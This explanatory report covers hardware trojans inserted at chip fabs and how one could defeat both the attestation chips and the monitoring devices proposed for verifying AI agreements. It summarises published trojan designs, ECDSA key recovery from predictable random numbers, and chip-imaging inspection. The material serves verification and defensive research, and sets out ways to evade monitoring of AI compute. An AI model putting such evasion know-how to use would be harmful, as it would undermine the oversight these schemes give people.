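# Hardware trojans inserted at the fab as a shared failure of AI attestation chips and monitoring devices

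## How chips are made and what AI verification asks of them

A hardware trojan is a hidden, malicious change to a chip's circuitry. Security researchers have worried about such changes for well over a decade, largely because many companies that design chips cannot afford to manufacture them. They send the finished design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others on silicon wafers in plants called fabs. Staff at the fab then have the whole design while it is still fairly easy to change.

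Trojans also matter to proposals for verifying international agreements on AI. Suppose two rival states agree to limit how they train or deploy their largest AI systems, and each wants to check that the other complies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, uses terms from computer security and calls the party being checked the prover and the party doing the checking the verifier. The prover's accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI workloads, could report on their own use. Separate devices in the same data center could observe the accelerators from outside and test those reports. A cheating prover would then have to get past both checks. But the accelerators and the monitoring devices both contain chips, which may come from the same plant. The question is whether, and under what conditions,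 a trojan inserted there could defeat both checks at once.

### From design code to shipped board

*Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023) follows a chip through production and lists who could alter it at each step. It was written for Cyberagentur, the German government's agency for cybersecurity innovation.

A chip begins as a specification, which engineers turn into design code in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The code looks like a computer program, but it describes registers (small stores of bits) and the logic between them. Design teams usually buy some blocks ready-made from other vendors, and a doctored block adds hidden circuitry to the design. A disloyal employee or a doctored design tool could also insert a few malicious lines.

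Software then translates the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other software positions the gates and routes the connections to produce the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, which goes to the foundry as a file. Some companies do this work themselves, while others give the code or the netlist to an outside design house, whose staff have full access to the design.

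The foundry, or a mask shop working for it, turns the layout into masks, the patterned plates the fab uses to print each layer on the wafer. The fab builds the transistors first, then the wiring on top. Someone at the foundry could edit the layout before the masks are made. They could also leave every shape as drawn and change only the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts.

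Finished chips go through electrical tests, in which machines feed in known patterns and compare the outputs with the expected ones, often using extra wiring that exposes the chip's internal state. Designers frequently encrypt or destroy that test interface afterwards because it would also expose secrets. The tests look for manufacturing faults, which occur at random places, so they can miss a trojan whose maker chose its location and may know the tests. Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers note in *Integrity at Every Link* that functional tests may not trigger a trojan, and that some trojans do not disturb the chip's function at all.

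The foundry or an assembly company then puts the chip in its package, a protective casing with electrical contacts. Workers there can no longer change the circuit's design, but they could hide an extra component or an antenna in the package. Board and equipment makers then mount the chip alongside others. They, and anyone who handles the goods in transit, could swap a genuine part for a doctored one.

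Sisejkovic and colleagues roughly score these opportunities by effort and impact. They base the effort score on the form in which the attacker gets the design, from 1 for design code to 5 for a finished device, and halve it if the environment is untrusted. They score impact higher in an untrusted environment, and higher again if the attacker has direct access to the design.

| Where | What an attacker could do | Effort | Impact |
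|---|---|---|---|
| Design owner | Add a trojan to the design code | 1 | 2 |
| External design house | Add a trojan to the design code | 0.5 | 4 |
| Foundry | Edit the layout | 1.5 | 4 |
| Foundry | Change the doping of existing transistors | 2 | 4 |
| Assembly company | Add a component to the package | 2 | 2 |
| Equipment maker | Swap whole devices | 2.5 | 2 |

Sisejkovic and colleagues conclude that design houses and foundries pose the greatest threat. That conclusion depends heavily on their scoring rule, which treats every foundry as untrusted. The scores rank opportunities that nobody has measured. The underlying observation, that both kinds of company receive the design before the chip is made, is more reliable.

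### Trojans, backdoors and firmware flaws

A trojan has a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the condition that activates the trojan, together with the circuitry that detects that condition. The payload is what the trojan then does. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023) gives the simple example of a time bomb. A counter, which is the trigger, advances until it reaches 2^k − 1, and then a small extra circuit, which is the payload, alters one of the chip's signals. If the counter advanced a billion times a second, a 32-bit version would go off after about four seconds, perhaps while the chip was still being tested, and a 56-bit version would take more than two years.

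Other triggers respond to a rare sequence of inputs, to temperature or to a radio signal, and some trojans have no trigger and act all the time. Payloads can leak secrets, change results, degrade the chip or shut it down.

The stage at which a trojan is inserted matters as much as its mechanism. Earlier insertion is easier and affects more, and fabrication comes late in the chain. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) distinguishes between adding, substituting and removing components in a layout that was clean when it reached the foundry. Adding components is awkward because the attacker needs empty space on the transistor layer and a free path for a wire from there to the target signal. The customer has little information about what was made when the chips come back. *T-TER* (2019), which proposes a defence against one family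 of trojans, describes the delivery as "a literal black box from the foundry".

A fab also receives the shapes without the code that produced them. To attack a particular function, its staff must first work out which of the chip's transistors perform it. Sisejkovic and colleagues distinguish trojans that need this reverse engineering from trojans that anyone could insert without it. The second kind might flip an arbitrary wire at an arbitrary moment, with effects that its maker can neither predict nor control, so it would be of little use to a state that wants false reports to look correct for years.

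As of January 2023, Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed hardware trojan outside research. The best-known allegation, that a trojan stopped a Syrian radar system from warning of an approaching air strike, remains speculation. They add that a company might well keep quiet if it found an infected chip.

Either the fab or the designer can make a chip untrustworthy, and the remedy depends on which one did. If the fab made a change, the chip no longer matches the layout that the designer sent, so an inspector can look for the change by imaging the chip layer by layer and comparing it with the layout. If the designer put in a backdoor, the chip matches its layout, so the inspector has to examine the design itself for hidden functions. Baker and colleagues point out that hardware security researchers often distrust only the manufacturer. In verification between the United States and China,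 the verifier might trust neither the designer nor the manufacturer.

Firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip, can contain mistakes even when the circuitry is exactly as intended. A firmware flaw affects every chip that runs the same code, whichever fab made it. The designer can usually repair it with an update, unless it is in the read-only code that the fab builds permanently into the chip.

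Unplanned security holes like this are common. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that became known in 2024 in the security features of Intel and AMD chips. A prover who can exploit one of those doesn't need a trojan. Corrupting a fab is worth the trouble mainly when the chip's other defences are good, as a serious verification scheme would try to make them.

### Attestation in four steps

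An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, its firmware or the software it runs. The attestation chip holds the signing key and produces the statements. It may be a separate chip or a block within the accelerator. Attestation has four steps.

1. Key. The attestation chip holds a private key, a long secret number that the prover should be unable to read or overwrite. The verifier has the matching public key, which can confirm signatures but cannot make them.
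2. Measurement. As the accelerator starts, the attestation chip computes a hash of each piece of firmware. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes at all. The chip folds each result into the next, so that measurement number i is H(previous measurement, code i), where H is the hash function. The last value then depends on everything loaded so far.
3. Signature. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the attestation chip signs the measurement together with that number. Without it, the prover could answer with an old statement from a day when the firmware was in order.
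4. Check. The verifier confirms the signature with the public key and compares the measurement with a reference value for approved firmware.

Reference values normally come from the company that designed the chip. If the verifier doesn't trust that company, Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover and verifier compute the values together by emulating a compliant boot on equipment that keeps the prover's secrets confidential.

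The check in step four shows only that someone with the private key signed the expected measurement. If the prover learns the key, it can load any firmware on the accelerator, use an ordinary computer to calculate the measurement the approved firmware would have produced, add the verifier's fresh number and sign the result. The signature is valid, so a more careful check would not expose the forgery. The verifier can revoke a stolen key only after it learns of the theft.

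A trojan could expose a key without transmitting it, by limiting the values that the chip's random number generator can produce. A sound 256-bit key has about 2^256 possible values. If the altered generator can produce only 2^32 different keys, about 4.3 billion, its output can still pass statistical tests for randomness, but anyone who knows how it was altered can try every candidate against the public key.

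The signing step offers a second opening. In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, every signature consumes a new secret random number k. The signature contains two numbers, r and s, where r depends on k and

s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n.

Here z is the hash of the message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Someone who can predict k knows everything in the equation except d, and can rearrange it:

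d = (s·k − z)·r⁻¹ mod n.

An attacker can then recover the private key from one ordinary-looking signature. The chip sends no extra data, so a guard on its communications would not detect the leak.

Some proposals would use random numbers in other ways. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, describes a design with thousands of small security blocks spread across an accelerator. Each block generates a random number and checks a signed licence before it lets the chip work. If the numbers repeated, an owner could reuse an old licence.

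### Devices that observe from outside

Monitoring devices have been proposed because verifiers have good reason to doubt what accelerators report about themselves. The main types differ in what they measure.

A network tap copies or hashes the traffic on a data link so that a verifier can check whether it fits the work the prover has declared. Baker and colleagues consider tapping the links between individual accelerators or those between servers. Accelerator links carry terabytes per second and use proprietary hardware, so tapping them would require redesigning cutting-edge components. Server links carry around 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to reach, but they reveal less. At these speeds a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it has to take random samples or process the data on the spot. Either way it needs a capable chip of its own. A tap that samples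 also needs good random numbers, because a prover who could predict the samples could send undeclared traffic between them. How to confirm from the captured data that a cluster ran only the declared program is still unsolved.

Analog sensors record physical quantities such as power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. The verifier uses these measurements to estimate how much computing took place and whether the declared work accounts for it. Power metering for a whole facility already exists, and Ansari rates it as deployable now for coarse detection, but he found no published study of how often it would mistake other heavy computing for AI training. Sensors have wide margins of error, so they could miss a small undeclared workload. The sensing element may be simple, but a chip still has to turn its signal into numbers and store or send them.

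A more ambitious design places a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the accelerator to monitor all instructions and data going in and out. Ansari lists this design among the mechanisms that still need research, and warns that concentrating enforcement in one processor creates a single point of failure.

The verifier also needs computers it can rely on to analyze data from taps and sensors. Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters" for this. The verifier would supply and secure the machines, while the prover would control what information leaves the site. Such a cluster could re-run random portions of the declared work and check whether the results approximately match.

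### Six layers and a common source

Baker and colleagues divide verification into six layers. One is on-chip and uses security features built into accelerators, including attestation. Two are off-chip, one using network taps and the other analog sensors, each backed by trusted analysis. The remaining three depend on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent" and argue that each, in its full form, could verify compliance by itself. They based the scheme on published literature and 18 expert interviews, and RAND released it before formal peer review. They acknowledge that the on-chip and off-chip layers will probably be open to circumvention until much more research and testing is done.

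A scheme like this relies heavily on its verification layers failing independently. A shared failure is a single cause that defeats two or more layers counted as independent. Suppose two layers each miss a violation one time in ten. If their failures are unrelated, both miss it one time in a hundred. If there is also a 5 percent chance that a single hidden cause has disabled both, the chance of a double miss becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6 percent, roughly six times as high. (These figures are invented; nobody has good estimates of the real ones.) Making either layer more accurate barely helps, because the common cause accounts for most of the risk.

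A trojan in the attestation chip and another in the network tap would be a shared failure if one fab inserted both. Baker and colleagues recognise part of this risk. They list untrusted suppliers among the main weaknesses of the on-chip layer, and they favour off-chip devices partly because a verifier could buy those through a supply chain it trusts. They also want both sides to vet the devices, scan them and take a random sample apart. The three technical layers are therefore independent only if the monitoring devices come from somewhere the prover cannot influence, or if inspection is good enough to find a trojan inserted by the prover's fab.

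The first condition is hard to meet because the prover has to let these devices into its most sensitive data centers, and a tap from the verifier's own fab might carry a trojan for espionage or sabotage. Each side therefore has grounds to refuse the other's chips. A fab that both accept would be the natural compromise, but if it also makes the accelerators, the two layers again have a common source.

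A trojan would not disable the personnel layers, because they do not run on chips, and these layers might even help reveal it. An interviewee who had worked in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chipmaker would by default know of a change to an existing chip's masks, because the change needs several sign-offs and leaves a paper trail. This is one person's account of normal commercial practice. A government that controlled the fab could give an innocent explanation for the change, or restrict the work to a few people it had vetted.

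## Trojans that researchers have built into chips

No one has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in the field, so the best evidence of what a fab could do comes from laboratories. Four research groups have designed trojans for a finished layout, and two of those groups had the altered chips manufactured. Most trojans published before 2013 are weaker evidence about fabs because they began as extra design code, which a fab normally never sees.

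Each design trades one risk of detection for another. An inspector could find extra circuitry, but a trojan without a trigger is active while the customer tests the chip, so the tests could reveal it.

### Changing the doping of a random number generator

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes a trojan made by changing the type of dopant in small areas of a logic gate, without adding any circuitry. A logic gate contains two groups of transistors. One can connect the gate's output to the power supply, which makes it a 1, and the other can connect it to ground, which makes it a 0. Normally the inputs determine which group conducts. The dopant change makes one connection permanent and prevents the other from forming, so the output stays the same whatever the inputs are. Every wire and outline in the layout keeps its shape.

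They assumed an attacker inside the foundry who can edit the layout before the masks are made. They considered the change practical because a commercial technique for hiding circuits from reverse engineers already used similar doping.

Their main target was a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. In this generator, a physical noise source supplies unpredictable bits, and digital circuitry uses them to refresh two 128-bit numbers, c and K. To produce an output r, the circuitry encrypts c with the standard cipher AES, using K as the key:

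r = AES_K(c).

The trojan fixes all of K, and all but n bits of c, at values the attacker chose. The attacker can then list every possible output by trying only the 2^n combinations of the remaining bits. The table shows how the search time falls as n gets smaller, assuming one machine makes a billion guesses a second. A thousand such machines could divide each time by a thousand.

| Unknown bits (n) | Possible outputs | Time to try them all |
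|---|---|---|
| 128 (no trojan) | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^22 years |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | About 585 years |
| 48 | 2.8 × 10^14 | About 3 days |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | About 18 minutes |
| 32 | 4.3 × 10^9 | About 4 seconds |

The change is hard to detect with statistical tests, because AES turns even very similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated. With n set to 32, the generator passed every test in the random-number test suite from NIST, the American standards agency.

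The generator also tests itself whenever the chip starts. It feeds known bits through the circuitry, computes a 32-bit checksum of the results and compares that with a stored value. There are only about 4.3 billion possible checksums, so the attacker can try different constants in simulation until the altered circuit produces the stored value. Becker and colleagues estimate that this takes about two billion tries on average. Intel had left out the usual test connections for security reasons, so a trojan that passed the self-test would pass functional testing as a whole.

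In *Keyed Logic BIST for Trojan Detection in SoC* (2014), Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues responded with a self-test that depends on a key. A fab that doesn't know the key can't search in advance for constants that would pass the test. Becker and colleagues had altered the layout of a design similar to Intel's, using a freely available 45-nanometre cell library, and reported no manufactured chip. Dubrova and colleagues therefore overstate that work when they describe it as an attack on Intel's processor.

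Looking for repeated outputs might also expose this trojan. A sound 128-bit generator practically never repeats an output. If n is 32, the generator has only 2^32 possible outputs, and there is an even chance of a repeat within about 77,000 of them. If n is 64, reaching an even chance takes about five billion outputs, or some 80 gigabytes of data, which is still far less work than the attacker's search. However, the inspector would need access to the raw random numbers, and a security chip may use them only internally.

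At n = 32, the trojan affects 224 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. It changes 4 of the 32 transistors in each flip-flop, or about 900 transistors in total.

Becker and colleagues also used doping to leak a key through a chip's power consumption. They targeted part of an AES circuit built in a style of logic that hides the link between power use and data. They altered two gates to draw extra current for certain data. Every output stayed correct, so functional tests could not detect the change. In simulation, an attacker who knew the pattern could easily pick out the right key, with a correlation of more than 0.99. The common power-analysis attacks the group tried worked no better than before, so the leak was useful only to someone who knew about it.

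Both trojans are permanently active and depend on inspectors being unable to see doping. Sugawara and colleagues showed in 2014 that electron microscopy can reveal doping changes.

### Swapping cells that look alike

Changing the doping inside a gate departs from the foundry's standard designs. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) examines an attack that uses only the foundry's standard parts.

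Designers build logic from a library of standard cells, which are pre-drawn blocks that each perform a small function. Dorschel and colleagues asked whether an attacker could replace one cell with another from the same library without an inspector noticing. A single foundry employee with access to the layout files could make the swap, as could an outsider who intercepted the files on their way to the foundry. Other staff would then manufacture the altered chip as usual.

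The group used electron microscope images that Puschner and colleagues had published in 2023. The images show four chips from the back, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre nodes. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean finer features. Vias, which are small vertical connections, appear as bright dots.

For each cell type, Dorschel and colleagues sampled 50 copies, lined them up and kept the dots that most copies shared, which removed much of the noise. They then compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, and scored each pair's similarity as the proportion of dots that coincide. If two cells have 16 distinct dots between them and 12 coincide, the score is 0.75. Two cells with a score of 1 cannot be told apart by their dots.

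Most cells were easy to distinguish, but five pairs had a similarity score of 1 at 28 nanometres, as did one pair at 90 nanometres and one at 40. The highest score at 65 nanometres was 0.97. Average similarity was also higher at 28 nanometres, at 0.5, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 at the other nodes.

Most of the lookalikes perform opposite functions. For example, a buffer passes a bit on unchanged, while an inverter flips it. Dorschel and colleagues call such pairs invisible inversions. An attacker can use one swap to reverse a decision inside the chip without any new wiring.

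To test this, the group laid out Ibex, a small open-source processor. Like most processors, it lets privileged software, but not ordinary programs, use protected memory. Two swaps in a 28-nanometre layout, or three in a 65-nanometre one, made the privilege check approve every request. Ordinary programs could then read stored keys or bypass the start-up checks on firmware.

Dorschel and colleagues confirmed the effect by simulating the finished layouts, without having the chips made. They could work out how the chips would look because existing photographs covered nearly all the cells they used. The trojan is probably harder to see at 28 nanometres, where it swaps inverters and buffers, because some pairs of that type look identical. At 65 nanometres, the group's own detection method caught at least about 80 percent of the swaps in eight of the ten most similar pairs.

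This trojan has no trigger, so a test program that deliberately made a forbidden request would expose it at once. The group examined only images and ran no electrical tests. They accept that microscopy sensitive to doping might tell some of the lookalikes apart. They also predict that the problem will get worse at more advanced nodes, but their most advanced data came from a single 28-nanometre library.

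Designers can avoid the lookalikes with little effect on the chip. When Dorschel and colleagues told their design software not to use the nine cell types involved at 28 nanometres, the chip's area grew by 0.013 percent, and timing and power worsened by less than 0.05 percent. An attacker could still insert the excluded cells, but they would no longer resemble anything in the approved design. This only helps if someone photographs the finished chip and compares it with the layout.

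### A trigger made from a capacitor

In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2016) considered the lack of a trigger a serious weakness of doping trojans. An attacker who can only modify existing circuits has little to build a trigger from, so ordinary tests are more likely to set off the payload. Becker and colleagues had doubted that a foundry could easily find room for extra gates in a finished layout, but Yang and colleagues made their addition small enough to fit.

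The time bomb described earlier counts events with digital logic, which takes up a lot of space. A2 counts them with a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Each time a chosen wire in the processor switches, a little charge flows into the capacitor, which leaks constantly. Occasional switching leaves the capacitor nearly empty, but rapid switching fills it until the voltage crosses a threshold. An added gate then forces one bit of the processor to a new value. When the switching stops, the charge drains within microseconds and the trigger resets.

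The group chose a wire that normal programs rarely exercise and connected the payload to the bit that records whether a program is privileged. An attacker's program could then exercise the wire on purpose and take full control of the processor.

Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker who has only the finished layout and doesn't know which tests the customer will run. This attacker can't enlarge the chip or move existing components, but there is usually some empty space, because cells fill only about 60 to 70 percent of a typical layout. Cells filled 80 percent of the group's own chip, and finding a gap was still easy.

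Finding the right wire and the right bit takes more work. The group had chosen and laid out the processor, so they already knew what each part did. They report that they could also identify the privilege bit in a version of the circuit without meaningful names, by simulating programs that changed the bit at known times. That makes the attack plausible for a foundry, although the processor was an open-source design with a public specification.

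A2 combines digital and analog behaviour, and no available tool could simulate the complete attack, so Yang and colleagues had the processor made in a 65-nanometre process. The trigger measured 6.4 by 2 micrometres, or about 13 square micrometres. A digital counter that did a similar job needed 91 cells and 382 square micrometres.

The researchers tested the A2 trojan on ten chips at six temperatures between −25 and 100 °C. Two versions, one with a single trigger and one with two combined triggers, worked on every chip at every temperature. None of the five ordinary benchmark programs set off either version. The trigger delayed the chosen signal by about 1.2 picoseconds in a processor with a clock period of around 4,000 picoseconds. In simulation it used at most half a microwatt, while the processor drew between 17 and 24 milliwatts when running the benchmarks. A customer who looked for A2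 by measuring total power or delay would be very unlikely to find it.

Five programs are a small sample of what a processor might run over several years. The trigger also needs its input to switch at a minimum rate. In separate test circuits, one type of trigger failed to fire on two of the ten chips when its input switched about 11 million times a second. The group tested only attacks in which the attacker could run chosen instructions on the processor. They expected less direct routes to work but did not try them.

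A2 adds transistors and metal that are visible under a microscope, but Yang and colleagues thought inspectors would struggle to pick out one gate among 100,000. They recommended that trusted circuits monitor the processor while it runs. In *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (2018), Hou, He and colleagues later proposed a way to detect analog trojans from within the chip.

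### A key leak inserted as a routine correction

*Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (2023), by Tiago Perez and Samuel Pagliarini of Tallinn University of Technology, describes inserting a trojan through an engineering change order, the process chip companies use to correct the mistakes they often find after finishing a layout. In this process, design software adds or rewires a few cells and leaves the rest of the layout alone. An attacker at a foundry may therefore not need an unusual circuit like A2.

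One research team built a trojan that makes a chip's power consumption depend on a secret key, so that someone who measures the power supply can recover the key. The team assumed the attacker was a rogue employee inside the foundry with access to the customer's layout. Its 65-nanometre prototype contained four encryption circuits, each with its own trojan. The team reported that the attack took little more than an hour to mount and worked on every sample tested.

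The hour measures engineering effort. An employee would still have to get the changed layout past the foundry's records and sign-offs, which the experiment didn't reproduce. The prototype was also built around the encryption circuits. In a larger chip, other components on the same power supply would add noise, so recovering the key might take more measurements.

Key leaks of this kind are an old idea. Yang and colleagues describe the first trojan designed for the fabrication stage as about 100 gates added to an AES circuit, which made the current vary with the key. Its designers spread each bit of the key over many clock cycles, which hid the signal but slowed the leak. Yang and colleagues objected that such a trojan is always on, does only one thing and requires physical access to the chip. The Tallinn prototype matters mainly because it showed, on a fabricated chip, that ordinary design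 tools are enough to add a key leak to a finished layout.

### Evidence from AI accelerators

The four groups worked on small processors and cryptographic circuits. Other researchers have looked at the chips that run neural networks.

*HAMLOCK* (2025) splits a backdoor between a neural network and the chip that runs it. A backdoored network behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. In HAMLOCK, the network does the hard part, recognising the pattern, so the trojan in the chip only has to compare a few bits and needs no arithmetic circuits of its own, whatever the size of the network or the pattern.

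The HAMLOCK researchers also tried pairing a hardware trojan with a network backdoored in the usual way, by training on doctored data. That didn't work, because individual neurons reacted too similarly to clean and doctored inputs for a simple circuit to tell the inputs apart. The attacker therefore has to prepare the network to work with the trojan, which requires influence over both the network and the chip.

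HAMLOCK was designed to make a model misbehave, whereas a cheating prover would want an accelerator to misreport its use. It still matters to verification because its trigger is an unusual pattern that software can produce inside the accelerator and a very small circuit can recognise. A prover supplies its own models and data, so it could in principle hide such a pattern in work it has openly declared. Nobody has yet shown this for a trojan that falsifies an accelerator's reports.

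*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) studies sabotage by a malicious foundry or a supplier of design blocks. Accelerators spend much of their time multiplying and adding. Since A + B equals B + A, an attacker can swap the wires going into an adder without changing any result. But the swap changes which transistors spend the most time under electrical stress, and those transistors wear out sooner. Eventually some calculations finish too late, which causes errors.

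In their simulations, after four years the attack reduced accuracy by an average of 51 percent for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and 14 percent for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A prover would probably not want this attack in its own accelerators. A state that buys chips from a rival's fab has more reason to worry, because the altered adders give correct answers when the customer tests them.

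### What the trojans would do to an attestation chip

The four trojans made for finished layouts would give a cheating prover different kinds of help.

| Work | Change | Evidence | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Doping of about 900 transistors, or of two gates | Simulation, 45 nm | Predictable random numbers, or a key leak |
| Dorschel and colleagues | Two or three swapped cells | Simulation, 28 and 65 nm | Full control for any program |
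| Yang and colleagues | A small analog trigger and an added gate | Ten chips, 65 nm | Full control for a program that activates the trigger |
| Perez and Pagliarini | An added circuit | Manufactured chip, 65 nm | A key leak through the power supply |

Weakening the random number generator is the most direct attack on attestation. If an attacker can predict the secret number k in ECDSA, they can compute the private key from one signature. The figures for the Intel-derived design don't carry over exactly, because that generator produces 128 bits at a time and k typically has 256. Generating k would take two outputs, and if the generator took in fresh noise between them, each would have its own n unknown bits.

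Designers can also make an attestation chip less dependent on its random number generator by using a version of ECDSA that calculates k from the private key and the message instead of drawing it at random. If someone also creates the private key elsewhere and loads it into the chip, a weak generator does little damage to the signatures, but the verifier must then trust whoever created the key.

An attestation chip may contain a small processor. Ibex itself is the processor core in OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip. A privilege trojan could give the prover's software full control of the processor, which might let it read the private key or change a measurement before the chip signs it. But a well-designed attestation chip runs only approved firmware, so the prover would first have to get its own code to run, perhaps through a minor firmware flaw that the trojan would make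 serious.

A verifier that can run its own tests on the chip has a good chance of catching the swapped cells, because they permanently disable the privilege check. A chip containing A2 would pass the same tests. To activate A2, the prover would have to make the chosen wire switch fast enough, but on a locked-down chip the prover might be able to do little more than send attestation requests. It is not known whether requests alone could activate such a trigger.

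A trojan that leaks a key through the power supply suits a prover well. Reading the key requires physical access, which a remote attacker lacks, but the prover houses the attestation chips in its own data center and could measure them for months. A sealed enclosure with its own power filtering might prevent the measurements, if the verifier could be sure that the prover had not opened it.

None of the four groups produced a false attestation. Forging reports with a stolen key is simple, but using control of a processor to produce false reports that stay consistent for years is a much larger task, and the experiments provide little evidence about it.

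### From test chips to a leading-edge accelerator

The manufactured test designs were much smaller than AI accelerators. The A2 processor occupied 2.1 square millimetres, while Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, has about 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres. The finest node in any of the four demonstrations was 28 nanometres, and that design ran only in simulation, at 50 megahertz. Leading-edge accelerators are made on much finer nodes, where transistors also have a different physical structure, so the doping trick in particular would need a new demonstration.

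A larger chip might help the attacker in some ways, because it has more places to hide a circuit and draws so much power that normal variation masks a small addition. Yang and colleagues expected A2 to be easier to build into a large Intel or AMD processor, because more of its wires would be suitable. But they also noted that such processors have several copies of the same unit, so an attacker's program might not always exercise the right one. An accelerator has far more copies. The researchers know the attack well, but they have not tested these predictions on a chip of that size.

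The gap is smaller for the attestation chip than for the whole accelerator. If the attestation chip is a separate part, it can be a simple chip made on an older process, similar to those in these experiments. If it is a block inside the accelerator, the leading-edge fab makes it with everything else, and the attacker has to find it among billions of transistors.

Finding the target circuit in a chip's layout is probably the least tested part of the threat. The research groups either laid out their targets themselves or worked from public designs, so they knew what they were looking for. Staff at a fab would start with an unlabelled layout of a proprietary chip. As Yang and colleagues point out, an accomplice involved in the design could supply the missing knowledge, and a state with influence over both the designer and the fab might find such an accomplice.

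## Searching manufactured chips for changes

A customer that doesn't trust its fab can photograph the chips it gets back and compare the pictures with the layout it sent. The main public test of this idea is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), in which a red team created differences between four real chips and their layouts, and a blue team had to find them. Dorschel and colleagues used the images from this test.

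The red team edited the layout files of existing chips so that each chip no longer matched its file, rather than having altered chips manufactured. The two methods are equivalent for a comparison of images. For example, if the edited file shows filler (the inert material between working cells) where the chip has a logic cell, the blue team sees what it would see if a fab had added that cell.

Each chip differed from the file in ten places. In four, the chip had a logic cell where the file showed filler, and in six it had a different logic cell from the one in the file. Across the four chips, 40 of about 3.4 million cells differed, or one in 85,000.

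### From the package to the comparison

The blue team worked from the back of the chip, which let it reach the transistors without stripping the wiring layers one by one.

1. Milling. A computer-controlled mill cuts in from the back and removes most of the silicon.
2. Etching. A chemical, choline hydroxide, dissolves the rest and exposes the underside of the cells.
3. Imaging. A scanning electron microscope takes many small pictures, and software stitches them together.
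4. Alignment. A program reads the position of every cell from the layout file, flips the coordinates because the picture shows the chip from behind, and corrects a slight distortion from the stitching.
5. Comparison. The program cuts the picture into single cells. Where the layout shows filler, it looks for vias, which would indicate a working cell. It compares each logic cell with a reference copy of the same type from the same chip and flags any that look different.

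The results were good at the three older nodes and noticeably worse at 28 nanometres.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
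| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 differences. Dust or debris on the samples caused false alarms at 161 cells across the four chips. Someone has to check each alarm by hand, but 360 suspicious cells out of 1.5 million is manageable. The hours in the table exclude this checking and sample preparation.

Better equipment was available. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, says in Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that some electron microscopes are designed specifically for photographing chips, and that working in a clean room would raise the detection rate further. He also expects machine learning to find the changes the team missed.

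### What the comparison can miss

Dorschel and colleagues caught all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed, with software that compared only the positions of the vias. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nanometres and from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometres. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nanometres, and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nanometres, where bright specks in the images looked like vias. The paper's text describes an improvement at three of the four nodes, but its results table shows one at only two. The work needed little computing power. The slowest step, extracting the vias at 28 nanometres, took 20 hours on a laptop. Manual review took two to four hours.

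However, the red team had chosen its replacement cells at random. An attacker who knows how inspectors work would choose a pair that looks identical, such as the inverters and buffers described earlier, and neither method would help. A better microscope might not help much either. Dorschel and colleagues considered stripping the chip from the front to photograph its lowest metal layer, but expected the most similar pairs to look nearly the same there too.

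The images also show only the lowest layer of the chip. An attacker who only rewired existing cells in the layers above would leave that layer unchanged. To find such a change, inspectors would have to remove and photograph the wiring layers as well.

Large chips also take a long time to image. The microscope took 36 hours to image slightly less than one square millimetre of a 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, one microscope would take about three and a half years to cover the 814 square millimetres of an H100, and the software would raise some 300,000 false alarms. A faster microscope or many microscopes would shorten the work, but the H100's features are also much smaller. An attestation chip of four square millimetres on an older process would take about six days, which is a strong practical reason to make it a separate part.

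### Making doping visible

Becker and colleagues' doping trojan leaves every via in place, so the blue team's method would not find it. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues made doping visible with passive voltage contrast, a technique from the study of faulty chips.

An inspector polishes the chip down to its contacts, the small metal plugs that touch the transistors. The microscope's beam then knocks more electrons out of the surface than it supplies, which leaves the surface positively charged. Electrons from the silicon below can replace the lost ones, and the doping determines how many do. A contact on a large conducting region receives plenty and looks bright. If a junction between differently doped areas cuts the contact off, it stays charged, pulls some of the escaping electrons back and looks dark.

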